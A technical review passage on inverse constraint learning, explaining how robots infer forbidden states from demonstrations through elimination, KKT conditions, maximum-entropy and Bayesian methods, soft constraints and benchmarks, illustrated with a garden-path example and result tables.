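Real motion is continuous, so sampling it at intervals can miss a violation and produce a false proof. The guarantee then covers only an enlarged version of the forbidden set. In a simulated car experiment in the 2019 paper by Chou and colleagues, the enlargement was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units wide, so the guarantee excluded nothing. The actual result was much better than the guarantee, although the learner wrongly marked some safe cells as forbidden.

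### Demonstrators who fall short of the best

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator always finds the best permitted trajectory. Chou and colleagues relax this assumption by letting a demonstration be worse than the best by up to a known fraction δ. If the aim is a short route, the demonstration can be up to 1 + δ times as long as the shortest permitted route. A demonstration of length L then shows only that every route shorter than L/(1 + δ) contains something forbidden.

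For example, if the person in the garden sometimes walks up to 25% further than necessary, the 6-step path gives a cut-off of 6/1.25 = 4.8 steps. The lawn route takes 4 steps, so the robot can still conclude that something on it is forbidden. At 50%, the cut-off is 4 steps, and the robot again knows only that the path is allowed.

A strict cut-off discards a lot of evidence when δ is large, so the 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues also gives a graded version. They tested it on human driving in a simulator, where the task was to steer round a box and between trees as quickly as possible. The learner treated any trajectory that took less than 90% of the demonstrated time as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being forbidden fell linearly from 1 to 0. If the human took 10 seconds, an alternative that took 9.5 seconds had a 50% chance of being forbidden. The solver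 then gave each cell a probability instead of a yes or no. The resulting map had a larger error than the maps from their other experiments.

The 90% figure was an assumption about the driver, and a learner that overestimates a demonstrator's skill can infer rules that don't exist. In the 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues applied the same cut-off to five demonstrations in which a person moved a model robot arm in virtual reality. The arm's hand was allowed to rotate fully around one axis, but after four demonstrations the learner had inferred that some of those angles were forbidden. The fifth demonstration happened to use them, which largely corrected the mistake.

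### Constraints in the gradients

Sampling better trajectories is slow when the dynamics allow few alternatives. Ten thousand samples for the simulated car took two hours on a laptop. Other methods avoid sampling by calculating how the reward would change if the demonstrator acted slightly differently.

Suppose a driver's reward at a speed of v km/h is −(v − 120)², which is highest at 120, but the driver always travels at 100. At 100, the reward is rising at a rate of 40 per km/h. The driver would gain by going faster but doesn't, so there must be a limit at exactly 100. If the driver instead travels at 120, going faster would gain nothing, so the learner can conclude only that any limit is at least 120.

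The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this reasoning to any number of dimensions. If the constraint is written as g(x) ≤ 0 and r is the reward, then at the best permitted point, under mild technical conditions:

∇r(x) = λ ∇g(x), with λ ≥ 0 and λ g(x) = 0

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest and how fast it rises. The multiplier λ measures how much reward the demonstrator would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. The condition λ g(x) = 0 means that λ can be positive only where g(x) = 0, where the constraint is said to bind because the demonstrator is exactly at its limit. For the driver at 100 km/h, g(v) is v minus the limit, so ∇g is 1 and λ is 40. Because λ is positive, the limit must be 100 km/h.

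An engineer normally knows g and uses these conditions to find the best x. A constraint learner has x and r from the demonstration and looks for a g and a λ that satisfy the conditions. For a whole trajectory, the equation has extra terms for the laws of motion, because changing one state also changes the later states.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* uses a solver to find constraints that satisfy the conditions for all the demonstrations together. In one test, five human demonstrations in virtual reality showed a robot bartender how to deliver drinks. In 17 seconds, the solver used them to estimate 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar and how close the arm may come to a customer.

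The KKT conditions hold for any trajectory that small changes can't improve, so the demonstrator doesn't need to have found the best route overall. If someone walks round the left side of a lake when the right side is shorter, no small change to their route would shorten it, so the conditions hold and the learner doesn't infer that the right side is closed. A learner that assumed the person had found the shortest permitted route would wrongly infer that the right side was closed.

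The learner can also prove less under the weaker assumption. The same paper describes two demonstrations that bend round a rectangular obstacle. If they are the shortest permitted routes, the shorter ones through the obstacle must be forbidden, and the learner can prove that a sizeable part of the rectangle is off limits. If they are only shorter than nearby permitted routes, an obstacle as thin as a line would explain the bends equally well, so the learner can't prove that any area is forbidden.

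More generally, the paper proves that a learner could establish from globally best demonstrations anything it can establish from locally best ones, provided it had every trajectory better than those demonstrated. In practice it has only a sample of these trajectories, and for systems with complicated dynamics the sample is so incomplete that the learner can establish more with the KKT method.

Gradients reveal a constraint only where it binds. Papadimitriou and Li (2023) show in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* that if the boundaries are straight and the learner knows when the demonstrator was touching one, two different points of contact are enough to determine that boundary in a plane. Higher dimensions require more points.

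The learner usually doesn't know when the demonstrator touched a boundary. In that case, Papadimitriou and Li search for the boundary and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions, adjusting each in turn. They add boundaries one at a time until the fit stops improving. In a two-dimensional navigation test with ten demonstrations, their method recovered most of the permitted region, while the earlier solver-based method identified only rectangles around the demonstrated trajectories. The two methods wrongly permitted forbidden states at about the same rate. However, Papadimitriou and Li chose starting points from which the demonstrator would run into the boundaries, and they warn that the results can be inaccurate without such contact.

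### Invented alternatives

The methods above need equations for how the system moves. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published one that does without them and invents its own better trajectories. They call it Counterfactual KKT, because it considers what the demonstrator could have done but didn't. It works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, using only the demonstrations.
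2. The learner takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and adds random noise to the actions. The network predicts where the altered actions would have led. The learner makes 64 variants of each stretch.
3. It scores each variant by the reward over those steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Without the estimate, a variant could score well by rushing into a dead end.
4. It keeps the variants that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions, and trains a second network, which represents the constraint, to rate them as forbidden.

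Another part of the training applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations and penalises the second network for rating demonstrated behaviour as forbidden. The learner never has to try a risky action, because the variants exist only in the model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the selection rule is sound if the demonstrator is the best possible, the model of the motion is exact, and the estimate of future reward is the most that an agent could earn from then on without breaking the constraint. Under these conditions, if a higher-scoring variant did not break the constraint, the demonstrator could have earned more by following it for 24 steps and then continuing in the best permitted way. But the demonstrator was already the best possible, so the variant must break the constraint somewhere.

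The real learner has only estimates, so its choices were checked against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variants it kept contained a violation. The violation could take time to appear. In a task where a running robot must not go too far backwards, none of the variants broke the rule on the first step, but 83% were in violation by the last step.

They compared the method with three others that learn from recorded data. ICSDICE learns a constraint, but needs a second set of recordings from agents that may break the rules. SMODICE imitates the demonstrator by matching the states it visits, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to produce a map of forbidden states. IQ-Learn produces a policy but no explicit constraint.

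In four simulated mazes, each method was scored on the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions, divided by the total area covered by either. The new method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. Each method had to mark 15% of the map as forbidden, so the scores test whether it put the region in the right place, but not whether it could judge the region's size.

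A planner that used the new method's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6% of its time cutting across the corners of forbidden areas. IQ-Learn almost never broke the rule in one maze, but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

In the robot tasks, the new method learned its constraint from 50,000 demonstrated steps. The other methods also learned from 200,000 steps of worse behaviour. The table gives the average number of steps that violated the constraint during a 1,000-step test.

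| Robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle at most 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position no further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The improvement on the half-cheetah is small compared with the variation between the ten runs, and could be due to chance. The other differences are more convincing. The new method also earned more reward than ICSDICE on the hopper and on the ant with restricted joints, but less on the other three tasks. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint "without unsafe data", as the paper's title says, but to train the robots' final policies they used the recordings of worse behaviour for their own method too, after removing the steps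 that the learned constraint rated as forbidden.

They also trained the constraint network on each kind of evidence separately. With only the invented variants, it ranked states well from safe to unsafe but rated every step in the test data as forbidden, because nothing in its training indicated what was allowed. With only the KKT conditions on the demonstrations, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks. Using both came closest to the true proportion of permitted steps.

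If the form of the constraint is known, the learner does not need invented variants. Zhang and colleagues gave the learner a single demonstration and specified that the constraint was a limit on backward movement. The true limit was −3. The learner estimated −2.98 for a half-cheetah but −2.05 for an ant, whose demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well.

The method still requires a known reward with usable gradients, and the weight of each part of the training had to be adjusted to suit the environment. It applies the KKT conditions to each step separately, because training on whole trajectories was numerically unstable. This leaves out some of the ways an action affects later states.

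The learned model of the motion is another weak point. It is trained only on good behaviour but has to predict the results of quite different actions. At the noise level used in the robot tasks, more than 60% of the altered control signals end up at the motors' maximum or minimum. If the model predicts wrongly, or the demonstrator missed a better permitted option, the learner can mistake harmless behaviour for a violation. On the hopper, about 8% of the variants the learner kept broke no rule, and it trained the constraint network to rate those as forbidden too.

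## How does a learner choose among constraints that all fit?

After elimination, the robot in the garden still has two possible rules, one that forbids only the lawn and one that forbids the road too. Both fit the person's walks along the path, but one may make those walks more probable. To find out, the robot has to know how often the person would use the road if it were allowed, so it needs a model of the person's mistakes.

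### The maximum-entropy demonstrator

Scobee and Sastry take their maximum-entropy demonstrator, who favours trajectories with a higher reward, from work on learning rewards that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. If ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) its total reward and C a set of constraints, then:

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over every trajectory ξ that C permits, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. The number β sets the demonstrator's skill. At β = 0 all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing a permitted trajectory with the highest reward.

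With β = 1 and all three routes open, the person in the garden would cross the lawn 84% of the time, take the path 11% and go round by the road 4%. Suppose the robot has seen five walks, all along the path. The likelihood of a rule is the probability of those five walks if the rule is true.

| Forbidden | Z | Chance of the path on one walk | Likelihood of five walks | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
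| Nothing | 0.0217 | 0.114 | 0.00002 | −10.8 |
| Road | 0.0208 | 0.119 | 0.00002 | −10.6 |
| Lawn | 0.0034 | 0.731 | 0.21 | −1.6 |
| Lawn and road | 0.0025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding the lawn raises the log-likelihood of the five walks by 9.3, which makes them about 11,000 times more probable. Forbidding the road as well raises it by another 1.6.

The second gain reflects a general problem. Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks leaves exp(β R(ξ)) unchanged for every observed trajectory and can only shrink Z, so it never lowers the likelihood. If any combination of constraints is possible, the rule that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do always has the highest likelihood.

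One remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the log-likelihood for each constraint the learner adds. Any penalty between 1.6 and 9.3 leads the learner to forbid the lawn and leave the road open.

The right penalty for adding a constraint depends on the number of walks, because each walk along the path adds 0.31 to the evidence against the road being allowed. With a penalty of 5, the robot would forbid the road after the sixteenth walk. The model supports this conclusion for a person with β = 1, who would take the road 27% of the time if the lawn were closed and the road open, and would avoid it sixteen times in a row with a probability of only 0.7%. But a more careful person, with β = 3, would take the open road less than 5% of the time, so the robot would need 103 walks to reach the same conclusion. For a perfect demonstrator, no number of walks would be enough. The robot's conclusion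 about the road therefore depends mostly on β, which barely affects its conclusion about the lawn.

### Adding constraints one at a time

The number of possible combinations doubles with each candidate constraint, so Scobee and Sastry search greedily. A candidate can be a single state, a single action or a feature, meaning some property that several states or actions share. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeats three steps:

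1. Under the constraints so far, calculate the probability that a trajectory includes each candidate at least once.
2. Set aside every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and pick the most probable of the rest. Forbidding it removes the largest possible share of Z.
3. Check how much closer the predicted trajectories would come to the observed ones. If the improvement is below a threshold, stop without adding the constraint.

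The third step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. In the garden, the divergence is 2.17 with nothing forbidden, 0.31 with the lawn forbidden and 0 with both forbidden. Forbidding the lawn therefore lowers it by 1.86, and adding the second constraint lowers it by another 0.31, so requiring a minimum decrease between those two values would keep only the lawn constraint.

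However, these figures are the same after one walk as after a hundred. So at a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the robot would forbid the road after seeing the person take the path once. In their own tests with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the data closely, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

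After choosing i constraints, the greedy search is guaranteed to have ruled out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would have ruled out. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. The guarantee is weaker in terms of likelihood. If the best pair would rule out 99% of the probability, it would make each demonstration 100 times more likely, but the greedy pair is only guaranteed to rule out 74%, which would make each demonstration about 4 times more likely. The guarantee also covers only how well the constraints explain the data, not whether they are the true constraints.

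Scobee and Sastry first tried the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It correctly found constraints on features, actions and states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agent was travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so it would hardly ever have made that move anyway.

They then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They had already learned the walkers' reward from walks across the empty floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden and left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked. The squares it did mark were enough to make a walk through the obstacle's other squares unlikely.

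Any method that penalizes each added constraint tends to miss part of the area a rule forbids. If every route across the lawn passes through the same three squares in a row, forbidding one of them is enough to explain the detour. Forbidding the other two would add to the penalty without explaining anything more, so the area the learner marks as forbidden may be much smaller than the area the rule covers.

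Penalising a learner for each constraint it adds also makes it permissive. The cautious strategy in Gold's setting was to choose the rule that permits the least, whereas a learner that looks for the fewest constraints permits as much as it can. If the gardener digs up the path, the cautious robot stays at the gate and the permissive one goes round by the road.

### The neural version

A greedy search needs a list of candidates, which a robot with continuous positions and speeds doesn't have. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network ζ instead, which gives each pair of state and action a score between 0 for forbidden and 1 for allowed. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, and it replaces the yes-or-no test in the formula for P(ξ | C). The learner can then improve the likelihood gradually, by following its gradient:

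average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over trajectories from the current policy

The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrator did, while the second lowers the scores of what a maximum-entropy agent would do under the current constraint. When the agent behaves exactly as the demonstrator does, the terms cancel and learning stops.

Each update therefore needs an agent trained under the current constraint, which makes the optimisation three levels deep:

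- The outer level adjusts the network ζ.
- The middle level adjusts a multiplier λ, the penalty for each unit of cost, where a trajectory's cost is 1 minus its score. It raises λ while the policy's expected cost is above a small allowance and lowers it otherwise.
- The inner level trains the policy to maximise its reward, plus a bonus for randomness, minus λ times its cost. The bonus is what makes the policy match the maximum-entropy model.

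The allowance has to be slightly above zero, because the network never gives a score of exactly 1 and no policy can have a cost of exactly zero. A method that looks for hard constraints therefore trains its policy under a soft one.

Training a new policy for every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy. They weight each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one, and train a new policy when the scores differ too much. In tests on a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, they found that both the weights and the limit on this difference were important.

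The penalty per constraint takes the form of a sparsity penalty here, which reduces the objective by δ(1 − ζ) for each trajectory, where δ is a constant below 1. Without it, the network would keep adding constraints, as the unrestricted likelihood does. After the network had forbidden the lawn, its policy would still take the road 27% of the time, and each of those trips would lower the road's score slightly further.

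In one experiment, an agent was supposed to travel clockwise round a track and collected a reward of 3 on certain tiles. An agent trained only on the reward stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the demonstrator. With the learned constraint, it went round the track. In two other experiments, a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot called the ant could run more easily backwards but were not allowed past a certain point. The method and a baseline built on adversarial imitation both matched the demonstrator's performance in these two experiments. In adversarial imitation, a network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent earns reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. A plain classifier, trained to separate demonstrations from the trajectories of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

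*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses the nested design. Its outer classifier separates the states the learned policy visits from those the demonstrator visits, and its inner policy adapts to the classifier.

### Unlabelled behaviour

The agent's trajectories usually overlap with the demonstrations, since even a walk that cuts across the lawn starts at the same gate. The gradient then pushes the scores of the states they share up and down at once. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) shows that this slows training and can lead the network to mark states as forbidden even though they appear in the demonstrations and are therefore safe.

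They treat the task as positive-unlabelled learning, in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be either. The demonstrated states are the positive examples. The agent's states have no label, because a trajectory that breaks a rule somewhere is mostly made up of harmless steps. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. Train a policy under the current constraint and run it from the demonstrations' starting points. Keep only the trajectories that earn clearly more reward than the matching demonstration.
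2. Measure how far each state on those trajectories is from the nearest demonstrated states. Label the distant ones as forbidden and leave out most of the others.
3. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states and the forbidden ones, including those from earlier rounds.

The first step uses the earlier reasoning about better trajectories. In the garden, a trip by the road earns less reward than one by the path, so the robot would never get a forbidden example from it, however many walks it saw.

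In one test, a robot arm had to learn a user's private speed limits, which were stricter than the arm's own, from 30 demonstrations. The resulting policy broke them on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the neural maximum-entropy method. In another test, the arm had to avoid tall cylinders. The method found 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of the area it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. The policy broke the rule on fewer than 1% of steps, partly because it stayed so far from the cylinders.

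The distance threshold now controls how much the learner forbids, as the charge did. At zero, the learner forbids nearly everything the demonstrator didn't visit, and at a large value it leaves real obstacles unmarked. Peng and Billard admit that the threshold is tricky to choose and strongly affects the results. For the half-cheetah, whose 18 measurements have different units, they chose the value by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained agent visits were forbidden.

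### Keeping several constraints in play

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possible constraint instead of committing to one. This probability is called the prior before the learner sees the evidence and the posterior afterwards.

Suppose the robot gives the lawn and the road a 10% chance each of being forbidden, independently of one another. After the five walks, it is more than 99.9% sure that the lawn is forbidden, and its probability for the road has risen to 35%. If it had started at 50% for each, its probability for the road would now be 83%. The prior acts as a penalty on each constraint. Odds of 9 to 1 against a constraint give a penalty of ln 9, or 2.2 units of log-likelihood, which is between 1.6 and 9.3, the range in which only the lawn is selected. A robot that kept only the most probable rule would treat the road as open and discard the roughly one-in-three chance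 that it is forbidden.

An exact posterior can't be computed when there are too many possible rules to list. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) approximates it with a variational method, which picks the closest match from a family of simpler distributions. A neural network gives each state-action pair a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the scores from 0 to 1. A narrow curve near 1 means the action is almost certainly allowed, and a broad one means the learner doesn't know. Training rewards a good fit to the demonstrations and penalises distance from a prior. The agent must then respect constraints that the learner samples from these curves, so it is more careful where the learner is unsure.

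Because this approximation gives each pair its own curve, the network can't express the belief that at least one of three lawn squares is forbidden without also allowing some chance that all three are open.

Other methods use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) represents the unknown constraint as a Gaussian process and combines this representation with the KKT conditions. It tests the method on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm with seven joints.

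### Learning soft constraints

Everything so far assumes a hard constraint, which gets a likelihood of zero as soon as a demonstration breaks it.

An early way around this was to learn costs within the maximum-entropy model, as *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) does. The learned cost works as a negative reward, which makes costly trajectories rarer without excluding them. Unlike the threshold in a constrained Markov decision process, it doesn't hold the average cost to a budget.

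Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a constraint that limits a policy's average cost to a fixed threshold. Their method alternates between two steps. The learner first finds the best policy under its current cost function and adds it to a collection. It then adjusts the cost function to make the lowest average cost among the policies in the collection as high as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the threshold.

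Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the person crosses the lawn one day in five. At first the learner has no costs, so its best policy crosses the lawn every day. To make that policy as costly as possible, the learner keeps the path free and raises the lawn's cost to 1, at which point the person's average cost reaches the threshold of 0.2. The best policy under this cost function crosses the lawn one day in five and takes the path on the others, as the person does, so the learner stops.

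Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's if no other policy earns the same expected reward. They don't prove that the learned cost function is the true one. In the garden, the learner has no reason to give the road either a high or a low cost.

The proof also no longer applies to the practical version. Finding the lowest-cost policy in a growing collection is difficult, so the algorithm instead raises the average cost of a mixture of the policies. To reduce the overlap problem, it gives less weight to policies and trajectories that resemble the demonstrator's, but this helped only a little. The simplified algorithm still converged in experiments. The table shows the mean squared error of the learned cost function in two grid worlds and two versions of cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole.

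| Task | Adversarial imitation | Neural maximum-entropy | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart-pole, staying off the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The comparison may be a little unfair to the maximum-entropy method, which ran mostly with its published settings and might have needed tuning for each task.

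Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of real highway traffic to learn a cost for each combination of speed and distance to the car in front. They could not measure the error in these costs because the drivers' true constraint is unknown. However, the two baselines gave high costs to more of the recorded combinations than their method did, and those combinations ought to be acceptable. If a demonstrator behaves suboptimally, Gaurav and colleagues expect their method to learn a false constraint that makes the behaviour optimal.

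### The first shared benchmark

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested their methods on tasks they had designed themselves. Liu and colleagues then built a common benchmark with five simulated robots and two driving tasks. Each robot had a limit on how far it could go in one direction, and ignoring the limit would earn it more reward.

The benchmark's driving tasks use 3,041 scenes cut from recordings of German highway traffic. The learner controls one car, and the others move as they did in the recordings. The demonstrations came from artificial agents trained with the true constraint, because a benchmark needs a known right answer and the rules that human drivers follow are unknown.

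The table compares the neural maximum-entropy method with the variational one. The violation rate is the share of 100 test runs in which the agent broke the hidden rule, and the reward includes only what the agent earned before breaking it.

| Task | Hidden rule | Violations, max. entropy | Violations, variational | Reward, max. entropy | Reward, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Position at least −3 | 40% | 0% | 3,020 | 3,810 |
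| Ant | Position at least −3 | 0% | 2% | 8,550 | 13,700 |
| Pendulum | Position at least −0.015 | 73% | 39% | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | Position at least −3 | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93.4 |
| Swimmer | Position at most 0.5 | 88% | 59% | 63.7 | 191 |
| Highway speed | At most 40 m/s | 31% | 24% | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Highway gap | At least 20 m | 41% | 31% | 2.15 | 4.60 |

The variational method usually did better, but it still broke the rule in more than half of the swimmer's runs. Adversarial imitation had the fewest violations on the highway, at 14% for speed and 19% for the gap, but this was because it drove very badly, with rewards of −19.3 and −17.0. It also broke the pendulum's rule in every run. When Liu and colleagues imposed the speed and gap rules together, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply.

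These results were poor for such simple rules. Peng and Billard point out that a limit such as "position at least −3" involves a single number, and that methods which handled it did relatively badly when the forbidden region had a curved boundary.

### Recent results

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) ran a harder comparison that used human demonstrators. For each of four simulated tasks, a person steered the robot from a keyboard and completed 40 demonstrations without a violation. Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates states by how closely they resemble demonstrated ones instead of choosing a constraint. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and caps the predicted future reward at that of a similar demonstrated state. The agent then has less incentive to enter unfamiliar states but can still learn how to return to familiar ones.

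The table gives the average reward, then the average cost of violations per episode. The maximum-entropy method ran with two groups of settings, and its figures are for the group with the lower cost.

| Method | Reach a goal among hazards | Circle within a boundary | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
| No constraint | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
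| Maximum entropy | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| Variational | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| Adversarial imitation | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent on every task, by 30% to 92%. But it earned less than half the human's reward on the first task, and its reward was negative on the last two. The variational method came close to the human on the circling task, where the only rule was a boundary, but among the hazards its cost was higher than the unconstrained agent's. No method combined a useful reward with a low cost on the two tasks that involved handling objects. The results also varied a lot between the three training runs. For example, SafeQIL's cost of 70 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

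Most of the methods got worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations in steps from 40 to 320 on two of the tasks, even though each demonstration adds evidence. On the first task, SafeQIL's mean cost plus one standard deviation rose slightly above that of the unconstrained agent. They hypothesize that the demonstrator's habits changed over several days of recording, so the same situation led to different actions on different days. The methods treated all the demonstrations as coming from one consistent demonstrator. The maximum-entropy model builds in this assumption by using the same reward and the same β for every demonstration.

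Even when the form of the constraint is known, the result can depend heavily on the method. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of −3 on backward movement for two robots, a half-cheetah and an ant. They also gave the form of this limit to ICSDICE, one of the methods they compared with their own. ICSDICE estimated the limit at −1.23 for the half-cheetah, which forbids 1.77 units of safe ground, and at −3.99 for the ant, which permits 0.99 units of forbidden ground.

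Most of these methods also require the demonstrator's reward as an input, and a wrong reward distorts the likelihood of every candidate constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops this requirement by grouping demonstrators with similar preferences and learning each group's reward along with the constraints that all demonstrators share.

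## What if the demonstrator's goal is unknown too?

So far, the robot in the garden has known that the person wants to save steps. Suppose it now knows only that the person always takes the path from the gate to the front door. The lawn may be forbidden, or the person may dislike grass enough to walk two extra steps to avoid it. Both explanations predict the same walks, but the robot, which doesn't mind grass, may cross the lawn only if the second is correct.

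The robot can sometimes tell a mild dislike of crossing the grass from a prohibition. Suppose crossing the grass bothers the person as much as 2.5 extra steps, so the lawn route is worth −6.5 and the path −6. A person who always picks the best route takes the path, just as they would if the lawn were forbidden. If the gardener digs up the path, this person crosses the lawn, because the road is worth −7, but a person forbidden to cross the lawn takes the road. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing the rewards distinguishes a penalty from a constraint.

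The robot can also learn from how often the person makes mistakes. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with β = 1 and this mild dislike would cross the lawn 31% of the time even with the path open, so a long run of walks along the path would rule out the mild dislike. But a dislike worth 20 steps would keep the person off the lawn in all of these situations, so the robot could not tell it from a rule by watching this person walk to the door.

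### Many rewards for the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is the best one. In every state, taking the policy's action must be worth at least as much as taking any other action, assuming the agent follows the policy afterwards. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, so multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution. The set is therefore usually large.

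To choose from this set, Ng and Russell added a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. They noted that other rules of thumb might be useful too, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In the garden, this might favour a penalty on one lawn square over a reward for every square of the path, but the robot would not learn from this whether the penalty represents a dislike or a rule.

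Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes no decision. More observation can remove some of the rest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a result by Amin and Singh that an observer could resolve that part by watching an optimal agent in environments with every possible set of dynamics. But real people are not optimal, and the paper describes an ambiguity that remains for that reason.

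### Wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π in every situation still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Any reward can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

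A constraint fits into this scheme as part of the planner, since it limits the policies the planner can produce. All of the following pairs would explain the walks along the path:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To save steps | Takes the best route that avoids the forbidden lawn |
| Nothing | Takes the path whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what they do now | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
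| Not to do what they do now | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To waste steps | Plans as the first person does, but with every reward reversed |

The first explanation seems the most sensible, and one might expect it to be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program recovers the policy by running the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
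2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code are enough to build the second, third or fourth pair in the table. These are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A pair that people would accept as a fair account of someone also has to separate their wants from their biases in every situation. This takes information that the policy doesn't contain, so the program is longer.

Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only one more line, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

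The first two steps are proofs, but the third is an informal argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. The proofs also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long, so the result applies only to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help pick out the sensible explanation.

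People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Constraint learners already make such assumptions when they take the demonstrator to be optimal, within a fixed fraction of optimal, or a maximum-entropy agent. These assumptions exclude most of the table, but they may be false.

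How the agent reaches its decisions is also evidence about its goal. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want him to win and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the reader knew what the variables stood for.

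### What varied tasks add

Even with a rational demonstrator, a learner has to separate the rule from the goal. Varied tasks help because the rule stays the same while the goals change. For example, a rational person's walks to the front door would never show the learner that walking on the road is allowed. The learner can see this when the person has an errand at a house along the road and walks on the road to get there.

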